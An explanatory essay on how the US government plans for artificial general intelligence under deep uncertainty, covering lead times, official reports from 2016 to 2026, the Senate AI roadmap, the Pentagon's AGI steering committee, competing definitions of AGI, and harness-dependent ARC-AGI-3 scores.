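# How governments plan for artificial general intelligence when nobody knows when it will arrive

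## What it means to plan for AGI under deep uncertainty

Since 2024 the United States government has treated artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the mental work people do, as something its national-security agencies should plan for. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive. Estimates range from a few years to several decades, and some people think it never will. Preparation also takes time. To open a secure computing site, the defence department has to get money from Congress, find land and electricity, construct the building, pass a security inspection and obtain clearances for staff. If this took five years, the site would open too late for AGI that arrived in three, while its original computers would be decades out of date if AGI took forty.

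Lead time is the time between deciding on a measure and having it work, and it can be long even for administrative measures. In December 2025 Congress told the Department of Defense to develop a standard method for assessing the AI models it uses. According to *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the department has to set up a team by June 2026, develop the method by June 2027, and assess its major AI systems by January 2028, about two years after the law passed. The commentary points out that companies release new frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) many times a year. The department may well have replaced some of the models it was using when the law passed before it finishes assessing them. Congress could have set shorter deadlines, but Basumallik and colleagues note that it sometimes sets deadlines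 that agencies cannot meet.

### AGI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

AGI is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how capable it must be, and Lawfare gives a common one: AI that could automate most job functions that require human thinking today.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability on most or all cognitive tasks. In the usual scheme, it is a theoretical stage after AGI (Business Today, *'AI is like fake news'*).

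The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean something different from superintelligence in the technical sense. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order under which federal agencies write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". The Hindustan Times printed the text in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. For the purposes of the order, the new name covers exactly the technologies that US law already classes as artificial intelligence, which it defines as machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. This definition is so broad that it plausibly includes spam filters. An American official who writes about SI may therefore mean ordinary software, and the label is not evidence that the government believes technical superintelligence has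 arrived.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

In everyday speech a risk is any danger, but decision analysts often reserve the word for cases where the people deciding agree on the probabilities. A car insurer, for example, cannot tell which of its drivers will crash next year, but its records might show that 5 in every 100 do, at an average cost of $4,000. The expected cost is then 0.05 × $4,000, or $200 a driver, and a rival with similar records would reach a similar figure.

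Deep uncertainty is what remains when that agreement is missing. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study of long-range policy from the research organisation RAND, gave the definition that analysts still use. Deep uncertainty exists where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of these:

- the model, meaning how the forces that shape the future act on each other;
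- the probabilities to put into the model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Parents who wonder what a six-year-old should study to have a good working life at forty face three kinds of uncertainty at once. They don't know how the economy will work by then, they have no agreed odds that any particular trade will survive, and they may not share a view of what a good working life is.

AGI meets every part of the definition of deep uncertainty. People disagree about how it might come about. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has suggested that more computing power and more complex models could be enough to reach AGI this decade, while others think the concept is too incoherent to forecast. They therefore disagree about probabilities too. Even people within one government disagree about values. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks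 of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI whose behaviour does not quite match what its users intend. A few weeks earlier, in a provision on the security of AI systems, Congress had told the same department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the benefit of reducing security risks. Basumallik and colleagues compare the memo with the provision and expect the department to lean towards speed.

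Experts can give probabilities for AGI, and many such estimates exist, but there is no accepted way to choose among them. The course notes *Deep uncertainty* distinguish storm surge, where long records yield widely accepted probabilities, from the future price of carbon, where analysts build probabilities from expert judgement. They put the long-term effect of AI on society and the economy in a third class, where nobody can quantify the probabilities reliably. The borders between these classes are soft, since even the storm-surge figures rest on assumptions.

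Disagreement about when AGI will arrive can determine whether a programme seems worth funding. A hypothetical programme costs $2 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if AGI arrives within ten years, and nothing otherwise. An adviser who puts the chance of arrival in that period at 40% values the programme at $8 billion, four times its cost, while one who puts it at 5% values it at $1 billion, half its cost. Reasonable people's estimates fall on both sides of the 10% break-even point, and more arithmetic won't settle the matter because they disagree about the probability itself.

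The usual way of planning is poorly suited to AGI because it depends on a forecast. In this approach, which RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls "predict-then-act," planners settle on a forecast and then choose the policy that suits it best. This works when the forecast is good, but forecasters can miss important factors. Most forecasters for the Channel Tunnel between England and France left out competition from budget airlines and the price cuts ferry companies would make in response to the tunnel. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than they had predicted. RAND's researchers developed an alternative called robust decision making, which starts from many possible futures and looks for policies that do acceptably well across them.

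### Preparing for an event without a date

Security planners have long prepared for events they cannot date. Health ministries, for example, stockpile antiviral drugs for the next influenza pandemic. Few people regard this as speculative, partly because planners can estimate the risk from past pandemics, which broke out in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Four in a little over a century is roughly 4% a year, which compounds to about one chance in three over a decade (1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34). The figure is crude because four events make a small sample, but two ministries using the same history will reach similar results, and each can work out how large a stockpile the risk justifies.

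AGI has never arrived before, so planners have no past frequency from which to estimate its timing. The lack of precedent is as consistent with arrival in 2028 as with no arrival this century. Planners have to rely on indirect evidence, such as trends in what AI systems can do and the judgement of people who study them, and experts disagree about this evidence.

Some people conclude that governments should wait until there is less uncertainty. But when about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society met in the US Capitol in September 2025 to discuss AGI, they broadly agreed that uncertainty strengthens the case for early planning, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026). The federation held the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and paid for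 the work, so the participants may not have been a neutral sample.

Uncertainty alone does not justify preparing now, because AGI might come sooner than expected or so late that today's preparations go to waste. The argument also depends on lead time. If a measure takes four years to work and AGI could arrive in three, a government that waits for certainty has in effect decided to go without the measure. The argument is strongest for cheap steps with other uses. The participants called these "no-regrets" actions, which in the strict sense are steps worth their cost whether AGI comes early, late or never. The case for starting now is much weaker for an expensive step that would be useless without AGI, and it depends on when AGI is likely to arrive.

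### What each kind of government document can do

US officials have written about AGI in documents with very different legal force, so the same sentence can be a nonbinding goal in one document and a binding order in another.

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, whose senators heard from more than 150 experts in 2023, published a roadmap in May 2024 that includes a paragraph on AGI. The roadmap's recommendations, typically worded with "encourages" or "supports", are not binding on Senate committees.

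A commission gives advice, usually with more staff and time to prepare it. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up to study AI, proposed in its 2021 final report that the government spend at least $32 billion a year on AI outside defence. Three years later, the senators were still urging their colleagues to reach that level "as soon as possible" and asking for emergency spending to close the gap.

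The most important statute here is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets US defence policy. Congress passes it every year almost without fail, which makes it an attractive place to put provisions on AI. The version for fiscal year 2026, Public Law 119-60, has a whole subtitle on artificial intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) uses the legally binding "shall" where the senators had written "encourages". It required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, and it requires his deputy to send Congress the committee's findings by 31 January 2027.

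Even so, a legal duty guarantees less than it seems to. Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and did not define the AGI that some of the most senior people in the Pentagon must prepare for. As of 30 June 2026, Basumallik and colleagues had found no public sign that the committee existed, though the law did not require the department to announce it.

An executive order directs the agencies that answer to the president. It takes effect quickly, but it cannot change a statute, and a later president can revoke it. Trump's order to replace "AI" with "super intelligence" applies to letters, websites, reports and other "non-statutory documents". The legal definition of artificial intelligence stands until Congress changes it, so Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November 2026, to draft legislation, as MeriTalk reported in *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’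 With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

Presidential and congressional instructions can also follow different schedules. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a national security memorandum, which is similar to an executive order, giving the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to revise their purchasing procedures so they could adopt the most advanced models quickly. Meanwhile, the team Congress created to assess AI models is writing its own purchasing guidelines on a much longer schedule. Basumallik and colleagues could not tell how the Pentagon would reconcile the two.

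Federally funded research centres are independent organisations that do long-term research and analysis for government departments. RAND, a nonprofit, runs several. The Senate group wanted more federal study of AI through such centres. Their work can shape what officials believe, but it does not bind them, and RAND prints a notice that its publications do not necessarily reflect the views of its sponsors. Some of RAND's work is also privately funded. Frederick S. Pardee, a private donor, paid for the 2003 study that defined deep uncertainty.

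### The order of tasks

The senators write that committees should define AGI with the help of experts, characterise how likely it is and how large its risks would be, and then develop a policy framework from that analysis. When the arrival date is unknown, the full sequence is to define AGI, estimate when it might arrive, assess the stakes, choose measures, set warning signs and assign the work. The last two steps are additions to the senators' list.

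Planners have to define AGI early because their other answers depend on the definition. At the Capitol meeting, one speaker described AGI as general mental labour available on demand, like having millions of programmers limited only by computing power. Another described a system that speeds up AI research. The two could arrive in different years, and a defence planner would worry about different consequences from each.

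A timeline is an estimate of when AGI will arrive, and it is most useful when it assigns probabilities to a range of dates. Congress took a step in this direction when it asked the steering committee to look across "multiple time horizons" without naming a year. The size of the stakes matters as much as the date, since a 5% chance of a catastrophe can justify more spending than a 50% chance of a nuisance. Planners therefore have to estimate the harm without waiting to settle when it might happen.

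Read literally, the senators' sequence is a predict-then-act approach, in which the government first estimates when AGI will arrive and then bases policy on that estimate. If the estimate spans several decades, planners have to look for measures that would work across the whole range. One plausible candidate is the ability to test AI models independently of the companies that make them, which the Federation of American Scientists listed among its options after the meeting. A government that buys and uses AI needs this ability regardless of when AGI arrives.

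More costly measures can wait for a warning sign, which is an observable event or measurement that planners choose in advance because it should change their assessment. A warning sign becomes a trigger when planners also decide in advance how they will respond to it. Lead time matters here too, because a sign that appears one year before a measure is needed comes too late if the measure takes two years to put in place.

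Someone then has to watch for the signs and have the authority to act on them. In the United States, at least two bodies now have part of that job. One is the Pentagon's steering committee, and the other is the "Super Intelligence Force", which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reported that the force should deliver a report within 120 days on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's role in managing it. Counted from the announcement, that deadline is 1 February 2027, one day after the steering committee's report is due.

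## What US government reports have said about AGI's arrival

In 2016 White House science officials expected AGI to be decades away and concluded that it should have little effect on current policy. In May 2024 a group of senators did not estimate when AGI would arrive, but asked their colleagues to assess how likely it was. Six months later a congressional commission urged the government to build AGI. These positions often rested on little evidence, and the policies did not always follow from the forecasts.

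### 2016 and 2017: decades away

The earlier forecast comes from *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the executive branch. The council's new subcommittee on machine learning wrote it after officials had held five public workshops and read 161 responses to a call for comments. The report uses "General AI" for a future system whose behaviour seems at least as intelligent as a person's across the full range of cognitive tasks. In a covering letter, President Barack Obama's science adviser and his chief technology officer called it very unlikely that machines would reach this level within 20 years (by 2036).

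The council had two main reasons. Researchers had tried for decades to reach General AI by extending narrow systems, which do one kind of job such as translating text or recognising images, and had made little headway. Private-sector experts also broadly agreed that General AI was at least decades away. The council warned about optimism too, citing the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, when it actually took forty.

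Other evidence in the same document fits the forecast less well. The council cited a survey of AI researchers in which half the respondents put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 at 50% or more. If one of them also thought it very unlikely by 2036, at 10%, they would have to see at least a 40% chance of it arriving in the four years between. The council reasonably called the survey's predictions highly uncertain, but its own twenty-year forecast had the same problem. It cited a review of past technology forecasts in which those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss.

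The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. It argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not those concerns were justified. Dealing with existing problems of security, privacy and safety would prepare officials for more extreme ones later. Meanwhile, the government could fund research on long-term capabilities and how to manage them.

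This resembles the modern argument for no-regrets measures, but it does not cover measures that are useful only if AGI arrives. A government confident that AGI is at least 20 years away can wait 15 years before starting a five-year building project. If AGI could arrive in six years, the government has one year to decide, and its near-term policy may have to change. The council's conclusion therefore depended on its forecast more than the "same policies" argument suggests.

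To check the forecast, the council recommended that its subcommittee follow milestones in AI and report on them regularly to senior members of the administration. It also wanted the government to watch progress abroad, and wanted companies to tell officials when a milestone seemed near. When the council asked researchers what such milestones might look like, some suggested a robot that could do the full range of routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others suggested a single method that did the work of several specialised ones, or progress on transfer learning, where a model uses what it learned from one task to learn another faster. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish could learn Chinese-to-French translation, or even Russian poetry, much faster.

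By the early 2020s a single language model could translate and write poetry, while household robots remained far behind. An official using this list of milestones would have had no rule for interpreting such mixed progress. The council also anticipated that competition might make AI companies more secretive, which would make monitoring harder.

The Pentagon received similar advice three months later. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, wrote in *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that AI was going through a revolution but that they saw no sign of one in AGI. They described AGI as a small research area that sought to build machines able to do any task a person might do. They thought it was better known among futurists and science-fiction writers than its size or success deserved.

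JASON based its findings on 17 unclassified briefings, largely from academics, over three days in the summer of 2016. The Pentagon had asked the group four questions about the state of the science. One was whether researchers had made the breakthroughs a machine would need to acquire knowledge in a general way. JASON answered "generally speaking, no", because AI was still advancing one domain at a time. Another question was about reasoning in open, uncertain settings. JASON considered self-driving cars real progress, but did not think that progress came from any element of general intelligence.

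The scientists therefore recommended that the Pentagon keep its AGI research "modest" and give significant support to AI that helps people do their jobs better. They also wanted the department to keep a knowledgeable staff who could follow the fastest-moving areas of AI. This second recommendation looks better now than the first. JASON expected deep learning, the technique behind the boom, to affect AGI only modestly, but it has since produced the general-purpose models that people discuss as a possible route to AGI.

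JASON also noted that successes in AI keep moving the boundary between AI and AGI. For instance, people long thought that the board game Go required general intelligence, until software beat the best players. This complicates any plan to act once AGI looks close, because each new ability can soon come to seem like ordinary software.

### 2021: a deadline for the government

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) was more cautious about prediction. *Artificial Intelligence in Context*, a chapter of its 2021 final report, says that the future of AI is difficult to forecast. It gives the example of systems that could write text almost indistinguishable from a person's, which few people would have predicted five years earlier. The science council had looked two decades ahead in 2016, five years before the NSCAI report.

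The commissioners still saw a fundamental difference between AI and human ability. AI systems had deep but narrow skills, and even the best of them lacked common sense. Models that learned one task often could not apply what they had learned to related ones. But the commissioners saw no slowdown coming. They pointed to the growth of investment in AI companies over the previous five years and to record world spending on research of all kinds, which had reached almost $1.7 trillion.

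The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025, according to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021). This deadline did not depend on a forecast of when AGI would arrive, because the agencies could start with the AI that already existed. The commissioners acknowledged in NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* that much about AI remained to be discovered, but thought they knew enough to begin.

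A deadline of this kind avoids having to predict AGI, but it is limited preparation for AGI. An intelligence agency could learn to use the AI of 2021 very well, say to sort satellite images, without considering what it would do if a rival had software that could replace most of its analysts.

### How the senators wrote their roadmap

In the summer of 2023, four senators held three briefings to educate their colleagues about AI. The four, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, were the Democrats Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, and Martin Heinrich, and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The third was the first classified briefing for the whole Senate to deal only with AI. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) described the briefings as off the record.

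In the autumn the group heard from its experts at nine "AI Insight Forums". Senators moderated and encouraged the guests to challenge one another. At the first forum Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg sat with civil-rights advocates and the leaders of large trade unions. Later forums covered subjects such as elections, privacy, jobs and copyright.

None of the nine forums was on AGI, although the last two were about AI risks and national security. The senators linked to the experts' written statements but cited none of them in the paragraph on AGI, so a reader cannot tell which arguments persuaded the senators or whether any expert gave them a probability.

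The group published its roadmap on 15 May 2024. The paragraph on AGI is on page 19, near the end of the recommendations, in the chapter on national security.

### The AGI paragraph, clause by clause

The senators begin by recognising a "significant level of uncertainty and unknowns" about general-purpose AI systems achieving AGI. They treat these systems, which companies were already selling, as a possible route to AGI, but do not predict that it will work. Officials in 2016 had seen a wide gap between the systems of the day and General AI, a claim the senators do not make.

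The senators also recognise that there is no widespread agreement on what AGI is, or on the threshold by which it "will officially be achieved". The word "officially" implies that somebody will have the authority to declare that AGI has arrived, but the senators do not say who. If a company announced AGI to impress investors and its rivals disputed the claim, officials would have no agreed way to decide whether a policy written for AGI applied.

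Because of these two problems, the senators encourage "the relevant committees" to define AGI better, in consultation with experts. They do not propose a definition or say what it should be used for. A definition that triggers export controls would have to be more precise than one that guides research, because a court might have to apply it.

The committees should then describe how likely it is that someone will develop AGI. The senators give no period, and a likelihood means little without one. An expert might think that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2100. Either number would honestly answer the senators' question, but a committee that heard only "90%" might start spending at once, when it might have done very little if it had heard only "10%".

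The senators also ask the committees to assess the size of the risks that "AGI development would pose". Because this wording refers to development, it plausibly covers dangers that arise before AGI exists, such as the theft of a nearly finished model. The senators do not ask for an estimate of the benefits, though a committee would need one to judge whether a restriction would do more good than harm.

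Finally, the senators want an appropriate policy framework "based on that analysis", so policy would depend on the estimate. This is their biggest difference from the science council of 2016, which thought near-term policy should be almost the same whatever one believed about superintelligent AI. The senators do not say what a committee should do if its experts cannot agree on a number, which is the most likely result given the disagreement they have just acknowledged.

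They also don't say how to carry out any of these steps. They name no method for estimating the likelihood, such as a survey of experts or a forecasting tournament, and set no deadline or budget. They were much more specific on other subjects. They supported a report by the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, on federal laws that affect AI innovation. They also endorsed a bill that would have the Bureau of Labor Statistics measure how automation affects jobs.

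The phrase "relevant committees" is a particular weakness because it assigns the job to no specific committee. Senate committees on the armed forces, intelligence, commerce and homeland security could each make a case for handling AGI, and the senators had noted in their introduction that AI does not fall neatly within any one committee's remit. Each committee can therefore reasonably assume that another will take it on.

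### Monitoring, proxy metrics and classification

Elsewhere in the roadmap the senators made requests that would help with AGI planning, though they did not connect them to the AGI paragraph.

The senators acknowledged that the intelligence agencies were already monitoring AI in adversary countries, "including artificial general intelligence". They wanted committees to consider a law to strengthen this work and help it continue over the long term, even when leaders and priorities change. But monitoring adversary countries would not tell officials much about American companies, which include several of the leading AI developers. In 2016 the science council had asked for monitoring at home and abroad. The closest the senators came to domestic monitoring was to suggest that committees explore the need for a centre where AI companies and the government could share information about risks.

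The senators also recommended proxy metrics, indirect measures that usually rise and fall with an AI system's abilities, for cases where nobody can yet measure those abilities directly. One candidate is the amount of computation used to train a model. The Future of Life Institute, whose president had spoken at one of the forums, discussed this measure in detail a month later in *Turning Vision into Action* (2024). The paper called training computation the best available predictor of a model's abilities before testing. It also warned that a single proxy would miss dangerous models as training became more efficient, and that companies could design models to stay just below a computation limit.

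They instead proposed several thresholds, any one of which would trigger an independent audit. Their examples included 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), or a given score on a capabilities test. If a company trained a very capable model with only 10²⁴ operations, a rule based on computation alone would miss it, but its test score could still trigger an audit. However, adding thresholds will also subject more harmless models to audits.

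Third, the senators asked for a way to decide when an AI system is so powerful that the government should classify it, because an adversary who acquired it would pose a grave risk to national security. They suggested the Department of Energy's treatment of "Restricted Data", a legal category for sensitive nuclear information, as a possible model. A committee could apply this test without settling what AGI is, because it would only have to ask what an adversary could do with a particular system. A narrow system that designed biological weapons might qualify long before AGI arrived, and a system that met someone's definition of AGI might not qualify if China already had one as good.

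Together, these requests contain many parts of a plan. Intelligence officers could watch foreign progress, proxy metrics could help identify which models needed closer study, and the classification test could lead to action. But the senators did not say who should combine the information, or what metric results should lead a committee to revise its view of AGI.

### The complaint that the senators deferred decisions

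Many readers noticed that the senators had left much of the work to others. The Future of Life Institute praised their grasp of the subject but feared that deferring to committees could delay legislation until it was too late to work. It pointed out that the senators had mostly asked committees to consider developing frameworks, which someone would later have to turn into laws. It also worried that the election that November would disrupt the Senate's priorities and personnel. That concern was justified, as Republicans won the majority and Schumer lost his post as majority leader.

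The senators said they had intended from the start to complement the usual work of committees, and that the forums were meant to help the whole Senate better understand the choices. Shortly before the roadmap was published, Schumer gave a more practical reason for this approach. Miller and colleagues reported that he told a conference the Senate would not wait for "one huge comprehensive plan". Committees could turn parts of the roadmap into bills as they became ready, and he thought a bill on AI in elections was nearly ready.

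This is a good reason for deferring on elections, where a committee had a bill and a date to work towards. It is less convincing for AGI, where the first task was to find out what the problem was and no committee was clearly responsible for it. Drawing on the senators' observation about jurisdiction, the institute argued that no existing committee or regulator is well placed to oversee a single AI system that works in schools, hospitals, banks and the armed forces. It wanted Congress to create a central federal authority for the most advanced general-purpose systems.

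The institute also disagreed with the order of the senators' tasks. It considered an agreed definition of AGI worthwhile, but did not think Congress needed one before acting. In its view, the risks grow gradually as systems become more capable, so a law could apply stricter rules to more capable systems whether or not anyone called them AGI. Legislators would still have to decide which systems the law covered, and setting a threshold for "advanced" systems raises some of the same difficulties as defining AGI. But Congress can set a numerical threshold and revise it later without settling what general intelligence is.

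People who wanted less regulation also found the roadmap inconclusive, but were happier about it. *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, took the document as evidence of profound uncertainty and a lack of consensus about how to govern AI. It welcomed the senators' decision to leave out most of the ideas that the Future of Life Institute favoured, such as a powerful new agency and compulsory licences. Both institutes thought the senators had left the main questions open, but they disagreed about whether an unsure government should wait. Their answers depend partly on how soon they think dangerous systems could arrive.

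### From the roadmap to a crash programme

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress every year on relations with China, advised Congress to establish a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop AGI. Rinko (2024) wrote in *Bipartisan Report Recommends Manhattan Project Approach to Develop Advanced AI Systems* that the aim was to outpace China.

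The earlier documents treated AGI's arrival date as something for officials to predict. If Congress paid for the crash programme the commission proposed, the date would depend partly on that decision, and forecasts made before it would no longer apply. China might respond by spending more, which would change the forecast again. A planner would therefore need at least two estimates, one with the programme and one without it.

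The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also of limited help because, as the senators had pointed out six months earlier, nobody agreed on a test for AGI. The original project built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, and its sponsors could tell that it had succeeded when a test bomb exploded in the desert. Without an equivalent test, the government could spend billions of dollars on an AGI programme and then argue about whether it had finished, or stop too early because a contractor claimed success.

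A month after the commission, a bipartisan House task force took a far more gradual approach. Its co-chairs were California representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat. The task force's 253-page report contains 66 findings and 89 recommendations, according to *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024). The members thought it "unreasonable" to expect immediate action on AI from Congress, according to Fox News' *House AI task force says 'unreasonable' to expect immediate congressional action*, and preferred a flexible framework with rules that differ by sector.

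On national security, the task force recommended "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the task force wanted the House Armed Services Committee to lead hearings, whereas the senators had not named a committee for AGI. But the House members were addressing weapons that the armed forces could already build or buy, and none of this advice depends on when AGI might arrive.

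Sector-by-sector rules suit an AI system that reads X-rays, since health regulators already know how to judge medical devices. They suit AGI much less well because, as the Future of Life Institute had argued in June, a system that can do most kinds of mental work does not belong to a single sector. The task force's approach is therefore a reasonable way to govern the AI of 2024, but it could leave a gap if general-purpose systems became much more capable before Congress returned to the subject.

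The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives no date for AGI. One of its many recommendations is that a centre in the Department of Commerce test frontier models for national-security risks. Such tests do not require a forecast of AGI's arrival, but they cannot replace one because they do not show how soon more dangerous models will follow.

Congress gave its most direct answer to the senators' request in December 2025, 19 months after the roadmap, when it ordered the Pentagon to set up the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. Congress assigned the work and set a deadline, which the senators had not done. It also moved the job from Senate committees to defence officials, who are likely to look at AGI mainly as a military question. But Congress did not define AGI, so the officials would have to start by defining it, the task the senators had also put first.

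## Defining AGI and estimating when it will arrive

The Pentagon officials who have to define AGI can choose from many definitions, and their choice will change the date they should plan for. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in California, of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues. The group asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their forecast reached 50% only in 2116, 69 years later. The two dates should be close together, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation.

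### What counts as AGI

Most definitions of AGI compare AI with people, but they differ on which people and which tasks. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) asked about systems with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains" in *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, compare AI with a well-educated adult. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a stricter definition, under which AGI could do almost all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects that take months. METR's version would probably arrive later, because a system could match a well-educated adult in a day of exams and still fail partway through a project that takes weeks.

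In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI by level instead of setting a single threshold for AGI. According to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the six levels are "No AI", "Emerging", "Competent", "Expert", "Virtuoso" and "Superhuman", with narrow and general systems graded separately. Officials could adopt different policies for different levels, but someone would still have to decide how many tasks a system must do to count as general.

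Other definitions depend on economic output. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Press reports in December 2024 suggested that the company's contract with Microsoft contained a second definition, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. An accountant can check a profit figure, but it is a poor measure of danger. A company might earn $100 billion from advertisements in an ordinary chatbot, and an AGI used only by a foreign government's spies might earn nothing.

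The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the most exact economic definition. AGI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks.

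The cost limit makes sense for studying jobs but much less sense for defence. If a code-breaker costs $100 an hour, the limit is $500 an hour, and a system that did the work better for $800 an hour would not count as AGI. An intelligence agency would very likely buy it anyway, and so would its adversary. Requiring commercial availability also excludes any system that a company or government keeps secret. AGI by this definition could therefore arrive years after the systems that worry defence planners.

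Some people prefer to define advanced AI by its strategic effect. At the Capitol meeting in September 2025, participants told the Federation of American Scientists that definitions tied to benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models, are poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They wanted to focus on systems that can automate substantial parts of research and development, work on their own for long periods, or meaningfully change military outcomes. This is closer to what planners need to know, but the effect depends on the user as well as the AI. For example, a model might transform a navy only if the navy had reorganised around it. Officials might therefore recognise this kind of AGI only after it had had its effect.

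### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize foundation launched in March 2026, shows how hard it is to get a simple yes or no from a definition of AGI based on a benchmark. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim. People can solve all of the games, but the first AI models tested could solve almost none. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's model and 0.18% for Anthropic's.

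In September 2026, OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, received two very different scores on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the "Standard" harness and 99.9% with the "Provider Adapter" harness. A harness is the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote as it played. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that it could reuse earlier work. The Provider Adapter run cost about $19,000, compared with about $26,000 for the Standard run.

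If Congress had passed a law that set the threshold for AGI at 95% on ARC-AGI-3, lawyers could have argued either way about whether Astra qualified, because it had two legitimate scores. One came from the Standard harness, which tests every company's model the same way. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The other came from the Provider Adapter, which shows what a model can do with features its own maker designed. The higher score matters more for a threat assessment, because an attacker will use the best setup available.

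The two scores soon caused confusion. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely repeated comparison set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, and TNW admitted that it had made the same mistake. Other models' scores also depend on the setup. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described tripling Sol's score. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger gain for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from 30.16% to 99.95%, though Strands Agents supplies the harness and reported the result itself.

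ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, although with the Provider Adapter the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched the test, it warned that a top score would not prove AGI, because the games are small, closed worlds with fixed rules. It is now considering harder tests. François Chollet, who created the series, has suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can devise a test that is easy for people and impossible for AI. This gives officials little to act on, because even if nobody can devise such a test this year, someone might next year.

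### The argument against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the concept itself is a problem, because talk of AGI makes it harder for their field to choose good goals. They say people who use the term assume they share an aim when they don't. Because the aim is vague, researchers can make claims about progress that no experiment could refute. Every definition also favours some human abilities over others, and this choice about values is often mistaken for a technical one.

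Blili-Hamelin and colleagues make three further complaints. First, money or luck can decide which goals prevail. They cite OpenAI's 2018 definition as an example because it puts economic value first. Second, developers who promise a tool that can do everything can put off deciding what it is for. Third, a few companies with enormous computing resources set the direction, while many of the people and academic disciplines that the technology would affect have little say. They want researchers to pursue many specific goals and to let more people choose those goals.

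They consider the reply that a better definition would solve these problems, and they credit Google DeepMind's levels of AGI with solving some. But they think people value AGI as a goal mainly because it gives the field a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many specific ones. They also doubt that a careful definition can overcome the term's cultural influence, which lets people who want more power or resources attach utopian or frightening ideas to AGI.

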